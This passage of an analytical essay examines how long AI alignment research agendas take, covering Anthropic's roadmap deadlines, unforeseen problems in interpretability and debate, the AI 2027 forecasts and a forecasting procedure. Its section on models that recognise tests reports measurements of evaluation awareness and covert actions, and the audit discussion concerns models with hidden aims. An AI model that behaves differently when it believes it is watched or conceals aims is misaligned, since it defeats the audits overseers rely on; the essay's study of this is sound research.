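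The empty result may mean the training data is fine. But Anthropic designed the check to find inconsistencies that Claude can detect, so the result would also be empty if Claude missed any problems there.

The July rewording also slightly loosened Anthropic's deadline for updating the public Constitution. Anthropic had first promised to do this within 90 days of relevant internal updates, but the 90 days now start when it deploys a model trained on the new version, which normally comes later. The company called this a clarification. The promise is the only part of the old goal that still has a time limit.

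Anthropic retired the remaining goals to think about which ones work best for alignment, and said it would publish more about its reasoning. It still expects to be running alignment audits consistently by the time its systems could automate the work of top research teams, which it thinks is plausible as soon as early 2027. The alignment part of the public roadmap has no dated goal that would show whether the work is on course. Amodei's 2027 target for interpretability isn't on the roadmap either.

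### Does a changed goal count as a miss?

If a date exists to organise work, moving it can be good management. Anthropic thought the broad security work would improve the safety of its systems more than phase 1 of the moonshot would, and delaying phase 1 for that reason would be sensible even if it looked bad. But only the first date is useful for judging how well the company predicts its own work, because a company that can move a date ten days before it is due never has to miss one.

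Anthropic met five of its seven closed goals as originally worded and by their first dates, to within about a week. The policy goal, one of the five, appears about a week late, but this is probably only a delay in reporting, since Anthropic (2026) gives June as the date of the framework that met it. Phase 1 was late, and the alignment goal was incomplete when its date passed. Anthropic itself counts six goals as completed and one as retired.

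The same record can serve as a small calibration set of the kind Trietsch and Baker recommend. Each goal's ratio is the time it took divided by the time first allowed, both counted from the day Anthropic set its date. The ratio was 0.72 for red-teaming, 0.93 for the data-retention report, and between 1.00 and 1.05 for three other goals. Phase 1 took 181 days instead of 43, a ratio of 4.2. The six ratios average about 1.5, or 0.95 without phase 1.

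One would expect teams to finish this close to the date if they work to a deadline, or report at it. The alignment goal has no ratio because Anthropic never finished it, so the average leaves out the goal that most resembles alignment research. None of the six is a good guide to a step like D. They were to choose projects, write a report and a set of proposals, make an inventory, and build two systems whose purpose the company could describe in advance.

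Some goals are also designed to be hard to fail. After the data-retention report, Anthropic had six weeks to either publish a new goal or announce that it wouldn't, and it announced that it wouldn't. One of its new policy goals, due on 15 January 2027, is to publish either a proposal for addressing the speed of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to publish one.

### Do the dates force anything?

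Anthropic publishes the dates partly to create what it calls a "forcing function". In the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it explains that safety work often needs several departments to cooperate, sometimes to their own disadvantage, and can conflict with immediate commercial priorities. A public date helps the work compete with those priorities. Anthropic says earlier versions of the policy had this effect on the protections it introduced against misuse and theft of its models.

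Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews AI companies' safety policies at length, doubts that the new version still works this way. He liked some details of the roadmap but read it as a plan that Anthropic can rewrite whenever it likes. The older policy was useful to outsiders because Anthropic had to do what it had agreed or admit that it hadn't, even when keeping its word had become burdensome. Now Anthropic decides for itself whether its arguments for safety are strong enough, and Mowshowitz thinks a company can always convince itself if the stakes are high enough. He also thought the goals were too modest for a company that expects AI to automate research, because they dealt with theft, misuse and monitoring rather than with AI systems rapidly improving themselves.

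Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, thinks the new version keeps the forcing function. He took significant responsibility for the change and argued that some of the old requirements had been distorting the company's safety work.

The record so far partly supports both of them. Anthropic finished a difficult research goal three months early, but outsiders can't tell whether it would have done so without a date. When it dropped the idea of a second data-retention goal, it explained that its internal processes would provide enough pressure, so it judged a public date unnecessary in that case. It also put a goal that wasn't due until July 2027 ahead of the phase 1 date, which means its current priorities outweighed the due dates.

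Chip suppliers followed their industry's roadmap because they would lose sales if they were late. When an Anthropic team misses a date, the company has to explain it on a public page. That is weaker pressure, but OpenAI's Superalignment team had even less, because the company's announcement didn't commit it to report how much of the promised computing power the team had received.

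## Which subproblems did the alignment roadmaps miss?

A roadmap date can slip because the listed work is slow or because of a problem nobody listed. Unlisted problems have caused delays in interpretability, AI debate, agent foundations and behavioural testing. Researchers in each field have partly dealt with the new problem, but several of the remedies created further problems.

### Neurons that stand for several things

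Step A of the audit would be easiest if each neuron represented one concept, because researchers could then label the neurons one at a time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) says this would be "very convenient", but reports that such neurons seem rare in large language models. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers had noticed this by 2017, and *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) quotes a description from that year of neurons that represent "strange mixtures of ideas".

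The 2022 explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. Two neurons, for example, can store five concepts if each concept is a direction in a plane and the directions are spread out like the points of a pentagon, 72 degrees apart. When one concept is active, its neighbours pick up a false signal about 31% as strong, which the network can mostly filter out. Confusion arises mainly when two concepts are active together. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, then when one concept is active, there is only about a 4% chance that another is too. With thousands of neurons, there is room for far more directions that barely interfere. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes such a network as a compressed version of a larger one in which each neuron has one meaning.

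Roadmaps written after 2022 included superposition, and Olah's plan put it ahead of scale. But they missed the new problems raised by the remedy, sparse autoencoders, which researchers trained from 2023 to reconstruct a model's activity from a few entries in a much longer list of features.

One missed subproblem is feature splitting, in which a concept that has one feature in a small autoencoder can have two or more in a larger one. *A is for Absorption* (2024) tested this with features for the first letter of a word. Detection of the letter L improved sharply when the detector could use two features instead of one, while detection of N hardly changed. So the number of units found in a model depends partly on the size of the autoencoder, and it isn't obvious when "find the units" would be complete.

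Absorption is worse for an audit. Suppose one feature is active on words beginning with S and another on the word "short". Training rewards the autoencoder for using few features, so the "short" feature can come to carry the information about the letter as well, leaving the S feature off for that word. Someone checking the S feature would see it work on nearly every example and miss the exception. This happened more in wider and sparser autoencoders. A feature for deception could have the same kind of gap, and the gap might include the cases the audit needs to catch.

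Autoencoders also leave some activity unexplained. In 2024 researchers at OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's activity. When they replaced part of that activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. Some concepts also aren't single directions. For instance, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. According to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), sparse methods can still find local structure in such cases.

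Nanda's team found that its autoencoder-based detectors were worse at recognising harmful requests than a plain detector trained on the model's activity, and in March 2025 it cut back its work on autoencoders. The 2022 explanation came five years after the 2017 observation, and four years later researchers still haven't agreed on a unit. They can often complete a particular task without one, but they need one for an audit that depends on step B.

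### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

OpenAI's 2023 plan relied on AI systems to help people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed one way to do this, called debate. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a human judge who could not work out the answer alone decides who won. The proposal assumed that lying is harder than exposing a lie. If one debater makes a false claim, the other can break it into parts, point to the false part, and repeat until the false part is simple enough for the judge to check.

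In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described a way for debate to fail, which they called the obfuscated-arguments problem. A dishonest debater can split a claim into parts so that one part is false but neither debater can tell which. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) credits Barnes with an example about prime numbers. Debater A claims that a 600-digit number is prime, but it is the product of two primes, the smaller of which has about 300 digits. A splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Debater B can run a quick test that proves the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, so B has to guess which range contains one. A blind guess is right one time in ten, and the debate then moves on to ten smaller ranges. After three rounds, B's chance of having guessed right every time is one in a thousand,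 and it takes about 300 rounds to reach a single number that the judge can check.

In the 2025 protocol, B gives a probability for each part instead of naming the false one, and A then has to argue that an estimate is too high or too low. B's estimates only have to be good enough that A, with its limited computing power, can't tell them from the truth. This lets an honest debater win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

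The proof assumes stability, meaning that tiny changes in the probabilities of the parts don't change the conclusion. The argument about primes fails this assumption. B could fairly put 90% on each of the ten ranges being free of factors, and moving all ten to 100% would turn "not prime" into "prime". With a million ranges, a change of one in a million in each would be enough. The protocol therefore stops A from winning with such an argument, but it also stops an honest debater from using one. After five years of work, the question had changed from how to expose hidden flaws to whether people's important questions have stable arguments, and nobody knows the answer. The proof also concerns the best strategies available, and doesn't show that training would find them.

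### Trusting a successor

An AI system that improves itself has to decide whether to trust the improved version. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky's 2013 announcement of a draft with Marcello Herreshoff, studies agents that approve building very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like repeating tiles. The natural plan was for each agent to prove that anything its successor proves is true.

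Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, rules this out if both agents reason in the same formal system $T$. Write $\Box P$ for "$T$ proves $P$". The theorem is

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box P \to P), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } P.$$

To trust its successor in general, the agent must prove $\Box P \to P$ for every statement $P$, including false ones. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove every statement, so its proofs would be worthless. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle. An agent can still trust a successor that uses a slightly weaker system, but then each generation is weaker than the last. If the first agent's system can be weakened only a hundred times, the chain of trust ends after a hundred generations.

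Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered partial ways around the obstacle. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that it doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs, but he didn't show that such agents do trust their successors. Twelve years after the first draft, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketched basic results on such trust for agents that maximise expected utility. These results are a start, but they concern idealised agents, not trained models.

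Work on logical uncertainty, a topic in MIRI's 2014 agenda, went better. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published logical induction, a method for giving probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It works like a market in which a share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, and the share's price is the statement's probability. The method sets prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. For example, when digits of pi would take too long to compute, a share in "this digit is 7" should settle near ten cents.

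The method appeared about two years after the agenda was published. It also helped with self-trust, because it broadly treats its future probabilities as reliable when it sets its current ones. Solving one problem on the list can therefore make another smaller. But the algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and it doesn't settle how to work out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, which is central to decision theory. MIRI's researchers still listed decision theory as an open problem in 2018.

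### Models that recognise the test

Behavioural testing relies on a model acting the same way in a test as in use. Researchers had warned since at least 2019 that a model might notice it was being trained or tested and behave accordingly, but OpenAI's 2023 plan had no separate step for this risk. It became a practical problem once models were good at noticing.

A 2025 benchmark used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources to measure how well nine leading models could tell tests from real use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports that the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts in which an AI system used tools to carry out tasks.

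Models' unprompted statements can suggest the opposite. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports measurements by the UK's AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being tested without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

A tester who counted only spontaneous mentions would have concluded that awareness had fallen by almost four-fifths, even though the newer model was more than three times as likely to recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* therefore treats mentions as a lower bound on awareness.

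Researchers can also examine models' internal activity. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple detector trained on this activity separated test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with scores above 0.7 at the best layer. This shows that the models represent the difference, but not that they act on it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes better evidence that they do, from 2025 experiments by Schoen and colleagues. When they inserted or removed reasoning about being tested, the rate of covert actions changed.

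The measurements themselves have needed corrections. *EvalDetectBench* found that a set of questions that works for one model may not work for another, and that scores depend on which model wrote the transcripts. Developers can make tests more realistic, or suppress the model's sense of being tested, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither method shows what a model would do if it recognised a test in a way nobody had thought to measure, so the problem is still open in late 2026. This affects step D of the audit, because a model might hide an aim only when it believes someone is checking.

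### Gorenstein's sixteen steps

One comparison is the long effort in mathematics to make a complete list of the finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry. For example, the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking unchanged form a group. Mathematicians can build every finite group from finite simple groups, much as they can build the whole numbers from primes.

In lectures in Chicago in 1972, Daniel Gorenstein set out 16 steps for completing the classification of finite simple groups. Aschbacher's *Daniel Gorenstein* (2016) reports that some senior colleagues regarded the programme as science fiction, but that it turned out to be remarkably close to the eventual proof. Some of the planned work was unnecessary, and Ronan writes in *The Classification* that Aschbacher began to shortcut many of the steps in the mid-1970s.

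In *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Aschbacher dated the proof's completion to the summer of 1980, with at least a thousand pages still unpublished. The proof still had a gap in 1981, when specialists agreed that it was done, because one of the unpublished papers, on a family called the quasithin groups, was incomplete. Aschbacher thinks nobody, except possibly Gorenstein, had a detailed outline against which to check the whole proof.

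Experts accepted during the 1990s that the gap was real. According to the mathematics magazine Plus, Aschbacher and Stephen Smith took seven years to close it. Even near the end, the date was hard to predict. In *Afterword to the article "A brief history of the classification of the finite simple groups"*, Solomon (2018) recalls writing in 2001 that the proof would probably appear that year or the next. Serge Lang telephoned to tell him that nobody can say a theorem will be proved until it is proved. The proof appeared in 2004 and was 1,221 pages long.

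Aschbacher wrote at the time that the classification could "(for the moment)" count as a theorem, and his caution was justified. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a version of the whole proof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every logical step. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) says that teams of AI agents wrote it in 24 days under human direction. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report that they found an issue in a published argument for one major component, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and took another route. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report, traces the flaw to a 1986 proof.

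Quasithin groups had been on Gorenstein's list from the start, but mathematicians wrongly considered that step finished for over a decade, even though their field has unusually clear standards for completion. Alignment researchers would find it easier to make the same mistake with a step such as "detection carries over".

### If every solution reveals new problems

Suppose that solving a problem reveals $m$ new problems of similar size on average, and that each of those reveals $m$ more. The total work, counting the original problem as 1, is

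$$1 + m + m^2 + m^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-m} \quad \text{for } m < 1.$$

The work doubles at $m = 0.5$, grows fivefold at $m = 0.8$, and has no finite average at $m = 1$. The formula is the same as for a loop that returns to an earlier step, except that $m$ here is an average number of problems, so it can exceed 1.

There is wide variation around the average. The table assumes that the number of new problems follows a Poisson distribution, the same distribution used for the number of steps finished in five years.

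| New problems per solution ($m$) | Average total work | Chance of no new problem at all | Chance that total work exceeds 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | 1% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 45% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | 17% |
| 1 | unlimited | 37% | 25% |

When $m$ is 0.8, nearly half of problems turn out to be no bigger than they looked, so a team whose first problem went smoothly has learned little about $m$. When $m$ is exactly 1, every chain of problems eventually ends, but a few are so long that the average length is infinite. When $m$ is above 1, some chains never end. At 1.2, about 31% of them don't.

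Uncertainty about $m$ raises the estimate. If 0.5 and 0.9 seem equally likely, the average total is 6, while the midpoint of 0.7 gives 3.3. For step B of the audit, which has a mean of 3.5 years, a total of 6 would mean 21 years if one team did all the work in sequence.

Smaller problems count for less, so three new problems, each a fifth as large as the original, make $m$ equal to 0.6. The delay can also be shorter or longer than the added work. Separate teams could study splitting and absorption at once, which would make the delay shorter. In the classification, the delay was much longer. The quasithin proof makes up about 8% of the roughly 15,000 pages, but it moved the finish from 8 years after Gorenstein's lectures to 32, largely because people believed for years that there was nothing left to do.

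### Estimating the growth

A crude estimate of $m$ is the number of new problems divided by the number of remedies. Here is one count from the alignment cases.

| Remedy | What it left or brought to light | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Splitting, absorption, unexplained activity, concepts that aren't single directions | 4 |
| Prover-estimator debate | Whether important questions have stable arguments | 1 |
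| Logical induction | Making it fast enough to use | 1 |
| Trust results for expected-utility agents | Nothing clear yet | 0 |
| Asking models whether a transcript is a test | Questions that don't transfer, and scores that depend on who wrote the transcript | 2 |

Eight new problems from five remedies give $m = 1.6$, which would mean the work tends to grow faster than people can finish it. But someone else could reasonably merge splitting with absorption, or add a problem that this table leaves out, and get a different count. If the new problems are on average half the size of the old ones, $m$ is 0.8. If they are a quarter of the size, $m$ is 0.4, which multiplies the work by only 1.7. Even if everyone agreed on the counts and sizes, eight events are so few that a 95% interval for $m$ would run from about 0.7 to 3.2.

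The figure for Gorenstein's programme is far lower. If the quasithin gap and the flaw found in 2026 count as two new problems from 16 steps, $m$ is about 0.13 and the work grows by 14%. This ignores the steps that Aschbacher's shortcuts removed. Part of the difference is probably real, because the mathematicians knew what a finished answer would look like and alignment researchers often don't.

Part of it comes from how the cases were chosen. Superposition and obfuscated arguments are well known because they were surprises, and a problem that somebody solved without incident rarely gets a name. Suppose the true $m$ is 0.5, but an author only studies problems that revealed at least one new one. The average in that sample is

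$$\frac{m}{1 - e^{-m}} = \frac{0.5}{0.39} \approx 1.27.$$

If the true figure were 0.1, a sample selected this way would still average 1.05. The average can't be less than 1, since every case in the sample contributed at least one new problem. Anyone who estimates $m$ from a list of famous surprises will therefore conclude that the work never ends, whatever the true value of $m$.

The classification has the opposite bias, because people remember it as a programme that finished, and programmes with a high $m$ seldom finish. Recent remedies also look better than they should, because their problems have had less time to appear; the flaw in the 1986 proof went unnoticed for 40 years.

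A fairer estimate would start from a list that researchers wrote before they knew which items would cause trouble, and would also count the items they solved without trouble. MIRI's 2014 list of six topics meets the first condition. Only one of those topics, logical uncertainty, has had a success as large as logical induction, so after twelve years the list provides about one data point.

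## How would one estimate an alignment agenda's duration now?

None of the alignment programmes described so far has a calculated finish date. The nearest published attempt in AI is *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), produced with the forecasting company FutureSearch, which estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. This is an AI system that can do any coding task an AI company's best engineer can, 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human engineer. The forecast accompanied *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI systems become superintelligent within a few years.

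### Seven gaps to a superhuman coder

Their "benchmarks and gaps" model starts when AI systems match the best engineers on RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research tasks on which people work for about eight hours. It then lists what such systems would still lack. The table gives the median number of months that closing each gap would take at the 2024 pace of AI progress, with Lifland's 80% range in brackets.

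| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that take people about a month | 18 (2–144) | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals, with no tests to check work against | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 | 2 |
| The company's own specialised work | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 | 13.5 |
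| Anything else | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Each milestone repeats the one before it and adds a difficulty, so the gaps form a single chain and merge bias can't arise. Lifland and Jurkovic gave nearly all the gaps lognormal durations and sampled them with a correlation of 0.7, because the difficulties are probably related. The last gap is an allowance for unknown unknowns. Lifland's median for it is 5.5 months, but its long tail raises the average to about 13 months.

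The forecasters' estimates differed by the most months for work without tests, which is also the gap most like alignment research. Lifland guessed that removing RE-Bench's feedback would add 1 to 18 months, that this was 5% to 50% of the way to work that is very hard to check, and that earlier gaps would already have covered much of the way. He asked the AI model o3-mini to combine these guesses, and its answer seemed roughly right to him.

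The simulation also let AI systems speed up their own development, so later gaps took less calendar time. The model's median date was December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. Their overall forecasts, which allowed for things outside the model, were 2030, 2028 and 2033 respectively. In May 2025 Lifland revised the model, mainly to account for diminishing returns to research. His median moved to March 2030, with an 80% range from 2026 to 2095.

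### The critique, and what replaced the gaps

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist, published a critique of the forecast. It argued, among other things, that nobody can validate the gaps because they are guesses about a technology that doesn't exist. It also argued that the simulation didn't use the curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, and instead used start dates the forecasters had chosen themselves.

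Most of the critique concerned a simpler companion model, which extrapolates the length of task (in human working time) that AI systems can complete. This length is called the time horizon, and the research organisation METR measures it. In one version of the model, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, whether the horizon starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. Lifland and his co-authors replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (December 2025) that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling.

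titotal also ran the model backwards, and it implied that AI assistance had slowed research in the past. This exposed a bug. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the code multiplied the speed of software progress by about 3.06, when Lifland had meant 1.87. Fixing that alone moved the simpler model's median by nine months. All the corrections together, including some from another critic, moved it from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The authors still defended publishing the forecast, since the alternative to a model is intuition alone, and they think intuition works better with a model than without one.

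AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then replaced both models. It extrapolates METR's time horizon, uses a guess for the horizon needed to fully automate coding, and models how automation speeds up research. The median forecast for a superhuman coder moved three to five years later, more because of changes to the model than because of new evidence. In May, Lifland had preferred the gaps model because it listed the gaps explicitly instead of including them in the required horizon, as the new model does.

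Lifland still adds time by hand, and moved the new model's median for automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to account for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to the first model and later thought the adjusted date looked more accurate. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by August 2026 each forecaster was weighting three methods of estimating when automated coding would arrive. It also describes a model with three parameters, based on how much AI speeds up coding.

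One weakness of step lists, raised as an objection in *Comments on AI 2027*, is that people are bad at judging which abilities a task requires, so they discover more gaps after crossing the listed ones. But the largest known errors in the AI 2027 models came from the assumption about how much early progress speeds up later progress. An alignment forecaster who expects automated researchers to shorten steps B and D is making the same kind of assumption and should test it separately.

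### Plan A's ten years

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes a verified agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. Companies would pause in the mid-2030s at AI systems about as good as top human experts, and superintelligence would arrive around 2040. Its alignment work has four stages, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*:

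1. Build strong controls, with independently trained AI systems monitoring one another.
2. Use interpretability, better data and redesigned training to make expert-level systems that are honest and cooperative.
3. Set vast numbers of those systems to work on alignment.
4. Develop systems that people can understand more robustly, or prove safe.

The summary gives no duration for any stage. Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the plan, estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the research would take about ten years from the pause, although he also describes people trusting AI systems with some government powers around 2040.

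The length of the pause depends largely on factors other than alignment research. Arms-control treaties tend to collapse within a few decades. A country that hid 1.5% of its chips might need somewhat more than a decade to build a decisive AI system in secret, and improving hardware will eventually make cheating easy. These factors limit how long the agreement could safely last, so the decade is the time available for alignment research, not an estimate of how long the research will take.

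Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, also gave 80,000 Hours rough estimates of how long the work itself would take. He said that three months would be nowhere near enough and that it would probably take more than a year. He thinks a decade probably wouldn't be enough for humans alone, but a few years might be if a billion aligned AI researchers worked at 100 times human speed. He expects several halts to reassess and perhaps restart training, the kind of loop GERT represents. If alignment remains unsolved, Plan A lets the pause continue indefinitely.

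### The case against any number

Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the thing to worry about is whether researchers can test their theories and try again, not how long the work takes. In *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they grant that a hundred years with unlimited retries would probably be enough to align artificial superintelligence (ASI). But they think three hundred years without being able to test a theory on a radically smarter AI would very likely end in a wrong answer. Their example is the old consensus that the Sun goes round the Earth, which survived until telescopes showed moons circling Jupiter. They argue that if the first decisive test of an alignment theory is a hostile superintelligence, nobody will survive to correct the theory.

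In a GERT network, this means the last step has no arrow back. It also means a team can declare a step finished when it isn't, as the group theorists did with the quasithin case. Suppose 55% of agendas succeed, and a third of the other 45% falsely appear to. Then 70% appear to finish, and about one in five of those is wrong. Extra years don't reduce that share unless the tests improve.

The objection is strongest for a goal such as "superintelligence is aligned" and weaker for an audit of current models, where a team can survive a mistake and try again. Kokotajlo agrees that smart systems could hide failures until too late, but he hopes that controls would make mistakes with expert-level systems survivable. The main question is how far evidence from those systems applies to much smarter ones, which is step D of the audit on a larger scale. A forecaster can estimate when the audit will be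 finished without settling that question, but can't treat that date as the date when safety will be achieved.

### A procedure

1. Write a goal that an outsider could check. For the audit, another laboratory might supply twenty models, ten of which have hidden aims produced by a method the team hasn't seen. The audit passes if it finds nine of the ten and raises at most one false alarm.
2. Draw the steps, the arrows between them and every alternative route. Add arrows where steps need the same people, and mark steps that nobody yet knows how to do.
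3. For each step, ask for the chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded. Then ask how long the step would take if it succeeded. If several steps rest on one assumption, give that assumption its own probability.
4. Ask several people separately for a median and for the 5th and 95th percentiles, and fit a long-tailed curve such as a lognormal.
5. Add the chance that a failure sends the team back, and estimate whether a second attempt would be shorter or longer than the first. Multiply all the durations by a shared factor for causes of delay that affect the whole agenda.
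6. Add at least one step for work nobody has listed. In the AI 2027 model, that allowance made up 9% to 20% of the summed medians. The count of new problems per solved problem gives another guide, but a poor one while the cases are so few.
7. Simulate the network thousands of times, drawing the shared assumptions first, and record the share of runs that finish by each date and the share that never finish. Then run the same model on a piece of research that is already over, using only what people knew at its start. titotal's backward run found a bug that the forecasters had missed.
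8. Compare the result with a direct estimate of the whole agenda, preferably from people who haven't seen the steps. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* points out that working inside a model makes it hard to consider every factor.
9. Publish the forecast with its date, keep the old versions and score them. A simple score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Someone who gave 26% to an audit by year 8 would score 0.55 if it existed by then and 0.07 if it didn't, and lower is better.

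One agenda gives only one final score, so its steps need dated forecasts too. Forecasters can also score the pace before the end date. The August 2026 update put actual progress at 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, which means events were taking 1.1 to 1.4 times as long as estimated.

### The audit, assembled

The audit's durations and 55% chance of success are invented. The 55% comes from the example of five steps that all rely on the same concepts. The calculation treats the finish time as normally distributed, with the merge-corrected mean of 8.08 years and standard deviation of 1.28 years.

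| Calculation | By year 8 | By year 10 | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic PERT, one path | 69% | 97% | 100% |
| With the wait for the slower path | 48% | 93% | 100% |
| With a 55% chance that all steps succeed | 26% | 51% | 55% |

The last row can't exceed 55%, however long the team works. Waiting from year 8 to year 10 nearly doubles the chance of having an audit, but waiting longer adds at most four percentage points.

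The last row multiplies the chance of success by the chance of being on time, which assumes the two are independent. They probably aren't, because sound concepts should also make the steps go faster, and nearly all the agendas that succeed have sound concepts. Suppose sound concepts make every step 20% shorter than in the table and unsound ones make it 47% longer, which leaves the averages unchanged. The chance of an audit by year 8 is then 51% instead of 26%. This is why the procedure calls for estimating durations given success. If the estimates in the table are already conditional on success, the 26% needs no correction.

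The next table changes one input at a time. All its rows use normal approximations except the one with constant completion rates.

| Change | By year 8 | By year 10 | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 51% | 55% |
| Sound concepts also shorten every step by 20% | 51% | 54% | 55% |
| A, B, C and D have durations correlated at 0.5 | 30% | 49% | 55% |
| B takes a year longer on average | 17% | 46% | 55% |
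| Every step has a constant completion rate with the same mean | 24% | 34% | 55% |
| 30% of attempts at B send the team back to A | 18% | 36% | 55% |
| The concepts have a 50% chance of being sound, not 70% | 19% | 37% | 40% |
| One unlisted step comes last and takes two years, give or take one | 5% | 25% | 52% |

The loop row changes only the timing and keeps the 55%, because changing both would count the same failures twice. The unlisted step depends on the concepts in the same way as the other steps.

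The unlisted step has the largest effect on the chance of finishing by year 10, cutting it in half, while an extra year on B lowers it by only five points. The link between success and speed raises the chance of finishing by year 8 slightly more than the unlisted step lowers it. The chance that the audit will ever exist depends most on how likely the concepts are to be sound. A team would do better to spend a month testing the concepts and asking outsiders which steps are missing than refining its estimate of B.

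### What new evidence would change it?

Success at step A would raise the chance of ever having an audit from 55% to 68%, and success at C as well would raise it to 79%. Failure at A would do more damage than the diagram shows. Even if the audit turned out not to need A or B, it would lower the chance that C, D and E all succeed from 63% to 23%, because those steps rely on the same concepts as A.

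Time that passes without a result is also evidence, but it doesn't always narrow the forecast. AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of data should on average reduce the uncertainty about when coding will be automated, but that the uncertainty could increase if the expected date moved later, because the possible dates would then spread over more years.

A team should decide what counts as evidence before seeing it. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that AI revenue growing fourfold or more in 2026 would suggest earlier dates, and growing twofold or less would suggest later ones. For the audit, the team could write that it will raise its estimate for D if a method developed using planted aims finds an aim that arose by itself, and lower it if the method fails on the next generation of models.

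The measure also has to stay useful for the whole forecast period. Kokotajlo worried that METR would stop measuring time horizons by 2027, because it costs more to build longer tasks and to time people doing them. By July 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, METR's benchmark had saturated, which made it hard to tell whether the trend was speeding up as predicted. A detection rate on planted aims could also saturate, reaching 100% while step D was still unsolved.
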